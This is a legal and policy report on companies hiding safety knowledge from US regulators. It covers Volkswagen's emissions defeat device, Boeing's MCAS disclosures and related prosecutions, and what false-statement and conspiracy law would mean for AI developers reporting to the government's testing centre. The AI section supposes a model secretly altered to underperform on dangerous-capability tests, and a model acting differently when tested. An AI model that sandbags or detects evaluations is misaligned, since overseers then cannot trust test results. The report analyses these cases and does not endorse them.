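# Corporate Concealment of Safety Knowledge from Regulators, and What It Implies for AI Developers

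## Why regulators depend on what companies tell them

Corporate concealment of safety knowledge occurs when a company knows, or has good evidence, that its product or operation is dangerous and keeps this from the regulator responsible for it. In the United States, two carmakers, an airbag supplier, an aircraft manufacturer and a robotaxi operator have faced criminal charges over such concealment since 2015. The issue now also concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they run many of the tests that show what a model can do, and governments learn the results largely from them. The older cases are better documented. American prosecutors who settle with a company normally publish a statement of facts that the company has agreed to, as set out in the Justice Department's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*.

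Even an honest company knows more about its product than its regulator does, and this gap makes concealment possible. The company designs the product, runs the tests, reads the complaints and employs the engineers who know which results looked odd. The regulator has far fewer people and sees mostly what the company sends. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had 47 staff in the office that oversaw Boeing, 25 of them engineers and technical project managers, according to *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*, an article in The Columbian about a 2021 audit. About 1,500 Boeing employees did most of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, or roughly 32 for each member of the FAA office.

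Regulators depend on companies partly for financial reasons. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) traces the practice of handing certification work to whole companies back to the 1950s, when the aircraft industry was growing faster than the agency's resources. According to the FAA's history of the system, each later expansion was justified as a way to speed up service to the public and lower costs to government. The agency also argued that safety would improve because its own staff could turn to other problems.

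A larger staff would narrow the gap but not close it, because inspectors have to know what to ask about. After outside researchers found in 2014 that some Volkswagen diesels polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California's air regulator asked the company increasingly specific questions and tested cars themselves. Volkswagen employees still stalled them for more than 18 months, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

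The gap can also cause harm when no one is proven to have lied. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, partly because of a flawed flight-control design, killing 346 people (Insurance Journal, 2021). The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, the software involved, until after the first crash. It also concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, and it blamed weak guidance and poor communication, among other things. These findings leave open whether anyone at Boeing meant to deceive. A 2020 report by the majority staff of a House committee was harsher, describing a "culture of concealment" at the company (cited in Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2024).

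### Three ways of relying on the company

The legal arrangement under which a product reaches the market determines how much a regulator sees and when. American safety law uses three main arrangements.

Under self-certification, the company itself declares that its product meets the rules. Cars are the standard example. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the federal safety standards for vehicles but does not approve models before sale. The maker uses "reasonable care" to certify compliance and then sells the car, as NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) explains. NHTSA's compliance office later buys or obtains vehicles and tests them, which its *OVSC Mission* describes as random testing. However, in a December notice, NHTSA (2020) restated its view that the official test procedures govern the agency's own testing, and that a maker need not design a vehicle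 so that those tests can be run on it. For an unusual design, the agency may therefore have little evidence of compliance beyond the maker's own reasons for certifying it.

Safety standards also leave a larger gap, because a part can meet every standard, or fall under none, and still have a dangerous defect that compliance tests aren't designed to detect. General Motors and Takata were far better placed than NHTSA to notice the defects in GM's ignition switches and Takata's airbag inflators.

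Delegated certification means that the company's own staff perform checks on the regulator's behalf. In aviation, these staff work in a unit with an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The unit may, for example, inspect a finished airliner and issue its airworthiness certificate, the last step before delivery. The FAA says it has "never allowed companies to police themselves or self-certify their aircraft". The distinction is real, because ODA staff must follow FAA procedures and the agency stays directly involved with new and novel features, but the company still pays the staff. The inspector general found in 2021 that Boeing's arrangements did not make these employees independent enough. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, a 2024 report by an expert panel that Congress had ordered, found that a reorganization had reduced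 the opportunities for retaliation but had not removed them, particularly where managers set salaries or ranked staff for furlough.

The FAA can take back work it has delegated. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, then partly restored the power in September 2025, with Boeing and the agency issuing certificates in alternate weeks. Full restoration took effect on July 20, 2026. The FAA (2026) justified it with eight months of data in which inspections found comparable production quality whether Boeing or the agency had issued the certificate. This is decent evidence about how Boeing builds aircraft, but it has little bearing on how fully Boeing would describe a new design to the agency, which was the problem with MCAS.

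The strictest arrangement requires approval before sale, based on the company's own data, and new medicines are the usual example. A company must test a new drug in the laboratory, in animals and then in people, and send the evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which generally expects two well-designed clinical trials. A team of physicians, statisticians and other scientists reviews the data and can refuse approval. But the FDA's drug center "doesn't actually test drugs itself", according to the FDA's *Development &amp; Approval Process*, so its reviewers judge trials that the company ran.

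These arrangements differ most in who is harmed when a company submits no evidence. A drug company cannot sell a drug without submitting evidence, so it has a strong reason to submit a great deal, and the danger is in what it leaves out. A carmaker can keep selling cars without submitting any, which leaves drivers at risk from a fault until someone else finds it.

### Five duties

A "duty of candor" is a legal obligation to be truthful, and in some regimes complete and prompt, in dealings with a regulator. It can be divided into five parts. Two of them, the prohibitions on falsehoods and on misleading partial accounts, bind anyone who deals with a federal agency. The other three, the obligations to volunteer, correct and retain information, generally exist only where a statute or a regulation under it creates them.

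1. Do not state falsehoods. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1001 it is a crime to make a false statement to a federal agency knowingly and willfully, on a matter within its jurisdiction, if the statement is material, meaning that it naturally tends to influence the agency's decision. The speaker need not be under oath.

2. Do not mislead by leaving things out. A half-truth is accurate as far as it goes but misleads because of what it omits, and fraud law can treat it much like a lie. A pure omission, silence on a matter about which the speaker has said nothing, is generally no offense unless some other rule required the company to speak.

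3. Report known hazards unasked. This reporting duty comes from statute, usually with a deadline. Vehicle makers have one: a maker that fails to notify NHTSA of a safety defect or a breach of the standards risks substantial civil penalties. A company in an industry without such a law may often stay silent about a danger without breaking any duty to the regulator, provided that it says nothing misleading.

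4. Correct what has become untrue. A statement that was true when made does not turn into a crime because the facts later change, so an obligation to update normally needs its own rule. Some are mundane. Vehicle makers have 30 days to tell NHTSA of a change in their business details. Without such a rule the company still cannot safely repeat the old statement once it knows better, because it would then be telling a falsehood.

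5. Keep records and answer questions. Which documents a company must retain, and for how long, depends on its industry's rules, and the power to demand answers comes from a statute or a legal order such as a subpoena. Destroying documents in order to obstruct an investigation is a different matter and a crime for anyone. Volkswagen faced a separate charge for it.

The law against lying applies to everyone, including a company in a new industry on the day it opens. That company has to volunteer bad news only if lawmakers have already required it.

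### How the law holds a company to account

Civil liability means a company must pay penalties or compensation, or obey an order to change what it does. In a civil case, the government usually has to show only that its case is more likely true than not. Criminal liability requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction can bring further consequences, such as exclusion from government contracts. The same conduct can lead to both. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and a separate $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

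A company cannot form an intention, so American law attributes its employees' acts to it. Prosecutors must show that the employee was acting within the scope of the job and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company. This test is not hard to meet, because the company need not have profited and a policy forbidding the conduct does not protect it. In a 1985 case that the Justice Department still gives its prosecutors as an example, Automated Medical Laboratories argued that an employee of its subsidiary had acted out of personal ambition. The appeals court upheld the conviction because the employee's advancement depended on the company doing well and staying out of trouble with the FDA, so he had acted partly for its benefit.

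One employee who deceives a regulator can expose the whole company to prosecution, even if senior managers knew nothing. Prosecutors have wide discretion over whether to bring charges. The Justice Department's guidance lists eleven factors for them to weigh, including the seriousness of the offense, how far up the wrongdoing went, whether the company came forward, and whether civil penalties would be adequate. Coming forward counts as voluntary only if the company had no existing obligation to disclose, so a defect report that the law already required does not count.

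A criminal case formally begins with a charge. A grand jury issues an indictment, or prosecutors file a document called an information, which is the usual form when a company has already agreed to settle. From there the case can go to trial or end in one of several agreements:

- In a plea agreement the company admits guilt and is convicted, if the judge accepts the deal.
- In a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) prosecutors file the charge in court but suspend it, and drop it if the company keeps its promises for a set period.
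- In a non-prosecution agreement (NPA) prosecutors agree not to pursue charges in return for payments and promises, usually without filing anything in court.

Any of these may come with an independent monitor, an outsider who, for a fixed term, checks whether the company is reforming and reports to the prosecutors. Under Department policy, prosecutors should require a monitor to meet a demonstrated need, not to punish the company.

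Boeing's case went through nearly all of these forms. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, prosecutors filed a single charge with a deferred prosecution agreement in January 2021 and said in May 2024 that Boeing had breached it. They then negotiated a guilty plea, which the judge rejected that December, and signed a non-prosecution agreement in May 2025. The charge was conspiracy to defraud the United States, which means an agreement to obstruct a federal agency's lawful work by deceit. It doesn't require the government to have lost money, so it suits cases in which a company kept the government from making an informed decision.

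### The main cases

Deceit was central to the criminal case against each company below. Unlike the others, Takata mainly deceived its customers, the carmakers.

| Company | Hazard | Regulator | What it withheld | Outcome for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Diesel cars that emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road | EPA and California Air Resources Board | Software that recognized an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only then | Guilty plea, $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, monitor (2017) |
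| Boeing | Flight-control software that contributed to two 737 MAX crashes | FAA | The full range of flight conditions in which the software could act | DPA (2021), breach declared (2024), NPA and dismissal of the charge (2025) |
| General Motors | Ignition switches that could slip out of position, cutting engine power and disabling airbags | NHTSA | The defect itself, for more than a year after staff had identified it | DPA (2015) |
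| Takata | Airbag inflators that could burst and throw metal fragments at occupants | NHTSA | Bad test results, which staff altered or left out of reports to carmakers | Guilty plea to wire fraud (2017) |
| Cruise | A driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian after striking her | NHTSA and California regulators | The dragging, which the company left out of its written crash report to NHTSA | DPA (2024) |

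## Judging whether a regulator was lied to

A company can badly misinform a regulator without committing a crime, because its engineers may have been wrong or the agency may have asked an ambiguous question. To charge deception, American prosecutors mainly use 18 U.S.C. § 1001, which punishes false statements and some kinds of concealment, and 18 U.S.C. § 371, which punishes conspiracies, including those to defraud a federal agency. Volkswagen's case is a useful test of both statutes because the company admitted in detail what its staff had told regulators and what those staff knew at the time.

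### False statements and concealment

An individual who violates § 1001 normally faces up to five years in prison. Federal judges in Michigan, where Volkswagen pleaded guilty, can explain the offense to juries using the Sixth Circuit's *False Statements to the United States Government* (2026), a set of model instructions from the appeals court for that region. To convict someone of making a false statement, a jury must find five things beyond a reasonable doubt:

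1. The defendant made a statement.
2. The statement was false.
3. The statement was material.
4. The defendant acted knowingly and willfully.
5. The statement pertained to a matter within the jurisdiction of the federal government.

A statement counts as false only if it was untrue when the defendant made it and the defendant knew that. An engineer who gives the agency a mistaken estimate in good faith has not committed the offense. If the regulator's question was ambiguous and the answer may have been literally true, the answer cannot support a conviction. But a falsehood can be implied, and the Sixth Circuit has upheld a conviction on the reasoning that a person who uses an official document also asserts whatever the rules governing that document presuppose.

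A statement can be material if it was capable of influencing the agency, even if the agency did not believe it. A company that lies to an inspector who already suspects the truth can therefore still be guilty. In United States v. Gaudin (1995), the Supreme Court held that the jury, rather than the judge, must decide whether a statement was material, as it does the other elements of the crime.

"Willfully" means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, but not necessarily which law it broke. The defendant need not have known that a federal agency was involved or have spoken to one directly.

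Concealment is harder to prove because the prosecution must show that the defendant had a duty to disclose the fact and hid it by a "trick, scheme, or device". The Sixth Circuit defines that phrase as acting in a way intended to deceive others.

### Conspiracy to defraud the United States

Section 371 covers agreements to commit any federal offense and agreements to defraud the United States or one of its agencies "in any manner or for any purpose". To prove the second kind, prosecutors must show that two or more people agreed to obstruct a lawful function of the government by deceitful or dishonest means, and that at least one of them took a step to carry out the plan. The crime is the agreement itself, so the plan doesn't have to succeed.

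The statute does not define "defraud". Its accepted meaning comes largely from the Supreme Court's decision in *Hammerschmidt et al. v. United States* (1924). Prosecutors had charged thirteen people over handbills urging men to refuse to register for the draft in the First World War. The prosecutors relied on a 1910 case about speculators and secret cotton-crop figures, in which the Court had said that the statute covered any conspiracy to impair a government department's work. Chief Justice William Howard Taft thought this reading too broad. He wrote that defrauding the government mainly means cheating it out of money or property, but also means obstructing its lawful functions "by deceit, craft or trickery, or at least by means that are dishonest". The people behind the handbills had not defrauded the government because they had defied it openly.

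The same reasoning protects a company that openly refuses to give a regulator its data, since it may be breaking some other law but is not deceiving anyone. Silence alone is not enough to prove fraud either. In Klein, a 1957 case about whiskey dealers who hid income from the tax authorities, the appeals court in New York said that merely failing to disclose income would not amount to defrauding the government. It upheld the conviction because it found twenty acts of concealment, including false tax returns.

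Taft's opinion also established that the government need not lose any money, as long as the deceit defeats its "legitimate official action and purpose". By contrast, the wire fraud statute, which prosecutors often use against companies that lie to customers, protects only money and property. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), a builder had helped to write the bidding rules for state-funded projects in Buffalo so that his own company would win. The prosecution argued that he had deprived the nonprofit running the projects of information it needed to make economic decisions. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this theory because such information is not a traditional form of property. The justices reasoned that the theory could make almost any deceptive act a federal crime.

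Two years later the Court made clear that a scheme can be wire fraud even if the victim suffers no net loss. SCOTUSblog's *Kousisis v. United States* records a 9–0 judgment against a contractor who had won work from Pennsylvania's transportation department by lying about his compliance with a rule on disadvantaged businesses. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) explains that the victim in such a case may get its money's worth but has still spent the money in reliance on lies. But the fraud must aim at money or property, and the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) notes that the ruling does not extend to schemes against intangible interests, such as the public's interest in impartial government.

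Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, and a deceived regulator usually has no property at stake. The Supreme Court held in Cleveland v. United States (2000) that a state license is not property while the state still holds it. Wire fraud therefore fits a safety case mainly where the company also lied to its customers, as Takata and Volkswagen did.

The broad reading of § 371 has critics, including judges who have had to apply it. The Second Circuit (2012), which also decided Klein, discussed the reading in United States v. Coplan, a case about tax shelters sold by the accounting firm Ernst & Young. The judges noted that "to defraud" at common law meant to deprive someone of property by dishonest means. They added that the government's 325-page brief never quoted § 371 and relied entirely on Hammerschmidt. The government therefore seemed to concede that courts had created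 the crime, although only Congress may create federal crimes. Some defense lawyers also argue that the offense is too vague to give people fair notice of which dealings with the government are criminal.

The Second Circuit nevertheless upheld the theory, because the Supreme Court had reaffirmed its broad reading in 1966 and a lower court could not overrule it. A more substantive reply is that the need to prove deceit limits the offense, as it did in Coplan itself. Prosecutors said that a tax lawyer at the firm had coached a colleague to lie to tax inspectors, but the colleague testified that the lawyer had never told him to lie. The court found the evidence against the lawyer and one other defendant too thin to support their conspiracy convictions.

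This reply answers the vagueness complaint better than the complaint that judges wrote the law. Ciminelli shows that the current Supreme Court is willing to cut back a fraud theory that lower courts had used for decades, and it could do the same to § 371. However, § 371 is worded more broadly than the wire fraud statute, and SCOTUSblog's coverage of Kousisis still describes conspiracy to defraud the United States as not limited to money or property. A narrower reading would most weaken cases like Boeing's, where the only charge was conspiracy to defraud the government. Volkswagen's conspiracy count also rested on other offenses.

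### What Volkswagen hid

A carmaker needs a certificate from the EPA before it can sell a model in the United States, and must apply again for each model year. The application must include test results, and must describe and justify every "auxiliary emission control device", meaning any part of the design that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and adjusts the emissions controls in response. A device that weakens the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason is a "defeat device", and the EPA will not certify a car that has one. The Justice Department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with Volkswagen describes these rules and, in a statement of facts that the company accepted as true, how its staff got around them.

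In 2006 Volkswagen supervisors realized that the 2.0 liter diesel engine they were developing for the American market could not meet new limits on nitrogen oxides and still attract enough buyers. Engineers borrowed an idea from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, for software that could detect an emissions test. That May one of them warned colleagues by email that the function was "pure" cycle-beating and could not be used as it was. Others objected in the fall. At a meeting that November the supervisor in charge of engine development told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught.

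The software worked because the official emissions test is predictable. The car runs on rollers, called a dynamometer, and follows a published sequence of speeds. When the software detected this sequence, it ran the car in a mode that met the limits. Otherwise it switched to a mode in which the emissions controls were much less effective, and nitrogen oxide emissions sometimes reached 35 times the standard.

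In 2012 some of the cars began to have hardware failures. Engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much strain on the exhaust system. They decided to start every car in road mode and to use steering wheel movement to help detect tests, since nobody turns the wheel during a test on rollers. A senior supervisor approved this in April 2013. Volkswagen put the new function into new cars and later added it to older ones through software updates. Audi's 3.0 liter engine used a different method, injecting less of the urea solution that breaks down nitrogen oxides when the car was on the road, so the car could have a smaller tank and a larger trunk.

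The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned the West Virginia University research that exposed the gap between road and laboratory emissions. The researchers tested three diesel cars on the road, and the figure of about 40 times the limit comes from the two 2.0 liter Volkswagens. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. The California Air Resources Board, which issues its own certificates for cars sold in the state, then led the questioning in coordination with the EPA.

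Volkswagen engineers formed a task force to draft the answers. In April 2014 its members briefed a supervisor on the study and on the fines the company could face for each vehicle if regulators discovered the software. Supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. Over the next year or so the company offered regulators a series of explanations, along with software and hardware "fixes" that did not address the cause.

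By the summer of 2015 regulators were threatening not to certify the 2016 models. On August 18 supervisors approved a script for concealing the defeat device at a meeting with California officials the next day. One employee ignored the script and told the officials that some cars treated their emissions differently on test rollers than on the road. On September 3 a supervisor formally admitted to California and the EPA that the 2.0 liter cars had a defeat device. The EPA made its accusation public on September 18.

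### Testing the statements against the law

The plea agreement describes many separate statements by Volkswagen staff. The table compares the main ones with the requirements of § 1001. No court has made this comparison, because prosecutors did not charge Volkswagen under that section.

| When | What Volkswagen or Audi said | To whom | What was true | Under § 1001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model year from 2009 | The diesels met the emissions standards | EPA and California | They passed only because of the software | A false statement to the EPA |
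| Each model year from 2009 | Detailed accounts of the emissions controls, without the software | EPA and California | The rules required a description of such devices | Concealment, with a duty to disclose |
| On import | Engine labels stated that the cars conformed | Customs officials | They did not | A false statement, which prosecutors charged under a customs law |
| About 2014 | A software update would improve the cars | Regulators and customers | It also made test detection more accurate | Probably a false statement, as far as the EPA heard it |
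| October 1, 2014 | Driving patterns and technical issues explained the road results | California | The software explained them | Depends on the link to the EPA |
| March 24, 2015 | The 3.0 liter cars did not share the problem | California | They had at least one defeat device | Depends on the link to the EPA |
| September 3, 2015 | A supervisor gave the impression that he had not known about the device | EPA and California | He had helped to decide to hide it | Probably an implied false statement |
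| November 2, 2015 | The 3.0 liter engines contained no forbidden software | The public | Audi admitted a defeat device on November 19 | Normally outside the section |

The applications for certificates are the clearest case. Volkswagen told a federal agency in writing that its cars met the agency's standards, and its supervisors knew this was false. The statements were also plainly material, because the supervisors knew the company would not have received the certificates if it had told the truth. There is also strong evidence of willfulness. Besides the remark in 2006 about not getting caught, two supervisors told engineers in 2012 to destroy a document that showed how the software worked.

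Volkswagen's presentations to the EPA during certification would also support a concealment charge. Staff described the emissions controls in detail but left out the software. The application rules required a description of each device, so Volkswagen could not argue that it was free to leave one out. A carmaker without that obligation might have argued this, although a selective account can also mislead as a half-truth.

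The statements to California are less straightforward because the California board is a state agency and § 1001 covers only matters within federal jurisdiction. The prosecution would have to show that the lies also concerned the EPA's work. This looks feasible, since the two agencies were investigating together and a false statement does not have to reach the federal government directly. The Audi presentation had an immediate effect, with California approving the 2016 3.0 liter models the next day. The explanations about driving patterns did not end the inquiry, but they were capable of influencing it, which is all that materiality requires.

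Silence is the hardest conduct to classify. On August 5, 2015, two employees met a California official in Traverse City, Michigan, to discuss the road results and did not mention the software. The statement of facts records no lie at that meeting, so the meeting alone would make a weak § 1001 case. It fits § 371 much better, because supervisors had by then agreed on a strategy of concealment and the meeting was one step in carrying it out. Under the conspiracy charge, it also matters much less which agency heard which statement, provided the purpose was to obstruct the EPA.

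The public statement of November 2015 is at the other end of the scale. It concerned a matter the EPA was pursuing, and the company issued it on the day the agency accused it over the 3.0 liter engines, so a prosecutor could argue that it was meant to influence the agency. But it was a press release, not a submission to any agency, and the statement of facts does not identify who wrote it or what that person knew.

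### The plea

In March 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felony counts. The first was conspiracy under § 371 to defraud the United States, commit wire fraud and violate the Clean Air Act, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty*. The second was obstruction of justice, for destroying documents once exposure was near. The third, based on the engine labels, was importing goods by means of false statements.

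The plea agreement does not explain why there was no § 1001 count. One likely reason is that the conspiracy count already covered the same lies. The Clean Air Act's own false-statement offense also suited the facts better, because it covers omitting material information from documents that the Act requires, so prosecutors did not need to prove a separate trick or scheme.

Prosecutors calculated Volkswagen's $2.8 billion criminal fine from a loss of about $8.5 billion, a figure they had already halved to allow for the risk of losing at trial. Federal sentencing guidelines multiplied this by between two and four, partly because senior staff had taken part and employees had obstructed the investigation, which gave a range of $17.1 billion to $34.2 billion. Prosecutors took about 20 percent off the bottom of the range for cooperation, but gave no credit for coming forward because Volkswagen had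 not done so. They also gave the company credit for $11 billion that it had agreed to pay to consumers and into a fund to reduce nitrogen oxide pollution.

Fox Business' *Volkswagen Faces Up to Penalties* estimated that Volkswagen's other American settlements, including those with car owners, dealers and states, could cost more than $20 billion on top of the fine and the federal civil settlements. By this measure, most of the cost came from selling about 585,000 cars to people who had been misled about them. A company that deceived a regulator but few customers could expect to pay much less, since the corporate fine under § 371 is limited to the greater of $500,000 or twice the gain or loss from the offense.

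### Voluntary statements by AI companies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models largely under voluntary agreements with their developers. If a developer told CAISI that its model had failed at a certain kind of cyberattack when the company's own tests showed that it had succeeded, Section 1001 would probably apply. The section covers "any matter" within the jurisdiction of the executive branch. Its only exceptions concern court proceedings and certain dealings with Congress, so voluntary statements are not exempt.

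The developer might argue that CAISI has no jurisdiction because it cannot license or ban a model. A 1984 Supreme Court case, United States v. Rodgers, would be an obstacle to this argument. In that case, a man had falsely told the FBI that his wife had been kidnapped. He had volunteered the story, and the FBI was not regulating him. The Court held that a matter falls within an agency's jurisdiction if it belongs to the agency's official, authorized functions. Testing AI models seems to qualify when it is part of CAISI's assigned work.

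Materiality is easier to dispute, since CAISI may have no formal decision for a false statement to influence. However, the Sixth Circuit instructions refer to an agency's "decision" or its "function", and a false test result could easily distort the agency's evaluation or its advice to the rest of the government. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the person who made the statement knew it was false and knew that lying was unlawful. That could be hard to prove if a company's policy staff had passed on a summary from its engineers without knowing it was wrong.

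Section 371 could apply even without an outright false statement. Employees might agree to give CAISI a model they had secretly altered to perform badly on dangerous tasks, while letting the agency believe it was testing the product on sale. This would closely resemble Volkswagen's software, and it would be an agreement to obstruct a federal function by trickery. The case would be harder if the model behaved differently under test without anyone at the company intending it, because both statutes require a human who meant to deceive.

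These laws don't cover a good deal of what a government would want to know. A developer that finds a dangerous capability and never tells CAISI commits no offense under § 1001 unless another rule requires disclosure. The same is true of a developer that openly declines to answer a question.

Statements made only to the public are also mostly outside § 1001. A developer that exaggerates a model's safety in a blog post has not usually made a statement in a federal matter, even if officials read it. That changes if the company sends the same document to CAISI as part of an evaluation, because the agency may then rely on it. Lies to a state regulator or a foreign testing body fall outside the section unless they also concern a matter before a federal agency, as Volkswagen's answers to California did.

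## Judging whether a partial disclosure misleads

Because the law treats a half-truth more severely than silence, prosecutors and defense lawyers often argue over which one occurred. The cases against Boeing and Cruise both centered on omissions, and they are harder to judge than Volkswagen's because some officials at each agency already had the missing information.

### Half-truths and pure omissions

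The Supreme Court has drawn the distinction most clearly in cases about money. Universal Health Services v. Escobar (2016) concerned a teenage girl who died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic. Her mother and stepfather learned that few of the clinic's staff had the licenses or supervision that state rules required. The clinic had billed Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, using codes for specific services and types of professional. The bills did not mention licenses, but the Court held unanimously that they could still be fraudulent under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud on government programs. Anyone who read that a social worker had counseled a patient would assume that the clinic met the basic requirements for doing so. The Court called such statements half-truths and gave the example of a seller who tells a buyer about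 two new roads that may run near a property but not about a third that might cut through it.

Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners (2024) shows the limits of this idea. A Macquarie subsidiary stored high-sulfur heavy fuel oil, and an international cap on sulfur in shipping fuel was due to take effect in 2020. Securities rules require listed companies to discuss known trends that may hurt their business, but Macquarie's filings did not discuss the cap. After the share price fell, shareholders sued under a rule that prohibits false statements, as well as omissions that make other statements misleading. The Court ruled, again unanimously, that a pure omission does not breach that rule, even if another rule required the company to speak. Shareholders must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. Justice Sonia Sotomayor illustrated the difference with a child who doesn't tell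 his parents that he ate a whole cake, which is a pure omission, and one who tells them he had dessert, which is a half-truth.

Neither decision governs what a company tells a safety regulator. Escobar concerned a statute about claims on public money, and Macquarie concerned a rule that protects investors. But the Court in Macquarie took its definition of a half-truth from Escobar, so the idea does not seem to depend on the wording of one statute.

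In United States v. Safavian (2008), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., overturned criminal convictions for concealment because no specific rule required the defendant to disclose the information he had left out. David Safavian was chief of staff at the General Services Administration. Before joining the lobbyist Jack Abramoff on a golf trip to Scotland, he asked the agency's ethics officials whether he could accept the air travel, but did not tell them that Abramoff was interested in property the agency controlled. Prosecutors argued that once he had asked for advice, he had to disclose every relevant fact. The court disagreed, finding that general ethical standards were too vague to support a crime.

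Concealment is therefore much easier to prosecute when a reporting form lists the facts a company must give than when there is only a general expectation of openness. Half-truths are also hard to charge under the false-statement part of § 1001, since a defendant can often argue that each sentence was literally true. A carefully incomplete account is easier to charge under § 371, which prosecutors used against Boeing.

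### What Boeing told the FAA about MCAS

According to a Justice Department (2021) statement of facts that Boeing accepted as true, two groups at the FAA had to make decisions about the 737 MAX. One decided whether the aircraft met airworthiness standards. The other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much training pilots needed by comparing the new aircraft with the previous version. The groups had different staff and managers. Boeing divided the work similarly. A team of technical pilots was responsible for giving the training group everything relevant to its decision, while other employees dealt with the airworthiness officials.

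The training group could choose from five levels, A to E. A pilot could finish Level B training in a few hours on a computer or tablet, whereas Level D generally meant sessions in a full-flight simulator. Simulator training could have cost Boeing up to $1 million per plane, according to CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*. Boeing therefore made it a design goal that pilots would need no training above Level B. Mark Forkner, who led the technical pilots from 2014, wrote in a December 2014 email that if the company lost Level B, he would be blamed for costing it tens of millions of dollars.

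The new engines were larger than the old ones, and their position under the wings made the nose tilt up in a high-speed wind-up turn, a tight corkscrew that matters for certification but is outside normal passenger flying. MCAS pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. In its original form, it could act only in that maneuver, at roughly 0.6 to 0.8 times the speed of sound. Boeing employees, including Forkner, accurately told the training group about this limit in June 2015.

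Boeing then changed the software so that it could act at speeds as low as Mach 0.2, a fifth of the speed of sound, whenever the aircraft registered a high angle of attack (a steep angle between the wings and the oncoming air). This covered nearly the aircraft's whole speed range, including takeoff and landing. *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial* (2022), conference slides by Forkner's lawyers at Gerger Hennessy Martin, dates the change to March 2016. Boeing told the airworthiness officials, but not the training group, about the wider range. That August the training group provisionally chose Level B, partly because its staff still believed that MCAS worked only in wind-up turns.

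On November 15, 2016, Forkner was flying a simulator when MCAS activated at low speed. He told a colleague in an internal chat that it was now active down to Mach 0.2, and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because no one had told the two of them. Around the same time, a senior engineer confirmed to Forkner that MCAS could act outside wind-up turns and suggested he ask Boeing's specialists for details.

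Neither pilot told the training group about the wider range, and Forkner did not mention it when one of the group's employees asked him about the simulator session. A week after the session, Boeing returned a draft of the group's training report with Forkner's proposal to delete a reference to MCAS. "We agreed not to reference MCAS since it's outside normal operating envelope," he wrote. He repeated the request in January 2017.

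The final report, published that July, set Level B training and did not mention MCAS. Manufacturers must include certain information from the report in their manuals, so the manuals and training materials for American pilots left out MCAS too. Airlines abroad rely on the FAA's guidance, so the omission spread around the world, as Judge Stephen Higginson (2023) explained in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, when the crash victims' families challenged Boeing's agreement.

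### Statements that stop being true

Forkner's chat message raises the question of what people must do when they learn that something they honestly said is now wrong. Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American judges' decisions, a party to a business deal who learns that an earlier statement is no longer true must tell the other side before the deal goes through. No equally general rule covers dealings with regulators.

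The statement of facts in the Boeing case cites no regulation that required an update. Boeing admitted that both pilots understood they were responsible for telling the training group about relevant changes to the flight controls. Forkner had also written in August that the Level B decision was provisional and assumed no significant changes to the aircraft's systems. This is good evidence that he would have known the change mattered. It might not have been enough on its own for a concealment charge under § 1001, because a job responsibility is not the kind of specific legal requirement the Safavian court looked for.

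The pilots kept using the old account, so prosecutors did not have to rely on silence. Forkner's reason for deleting MCAS, that it worked outside the normal operating envelope, was arguably still accurate. Even after the change, the software acted only at a high angle of attack, and his lawyers describe it as something pilots would not see in a normal flight. But the training group had agreed to leave MCAS out when its staff believed only a wind-up turn could trigger it. By referring to that agreement, Forkner implied that nothing had changed. Boeing accepted in the statement of facts that its communications with the group included half-truths.

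Boeing's behavior after the Lion Air crash in October 2018 is an even clearer example. Forkner had left by then, and his colleague had taken over his job. The colleague falsely told an employee of the training group that he had not known about the wider range. He also caused Boeing to say in a presentation that the company and the group had "discussed and agreed on" removing MCAS from the report. This was true, but the presentation left out the chat messages and the fact that the group had agreed without knowing about the wider range.

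In the months before November 2016, by contrast, Boeing's engineers knew about the wider range but the technical pilots, according to their chat, did not. So the training group could make its August decision on outdated information without anyone being dishonest. Laws against deceit do little about this kind of failure, but a company can prevent it by making sure that design changes reach the employees who brief the regulator.

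### Forkner's trial and the claim that the FAA knew

In October 2021 a federal grand jury in Texas indicted Forkner for deceiving the training group, according to the Justice Department's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*. He first faced six charges, according to AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case*, but only four counts of wire fraud went to the jury. To prove wire fraud, prosecutors had to connect what Forkner told the FAA with money. They argued that his deception helped Boeing save tens of millions of dollars in penalties it would have owed airlines for extra training, Koenig (2022) reported in *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*.

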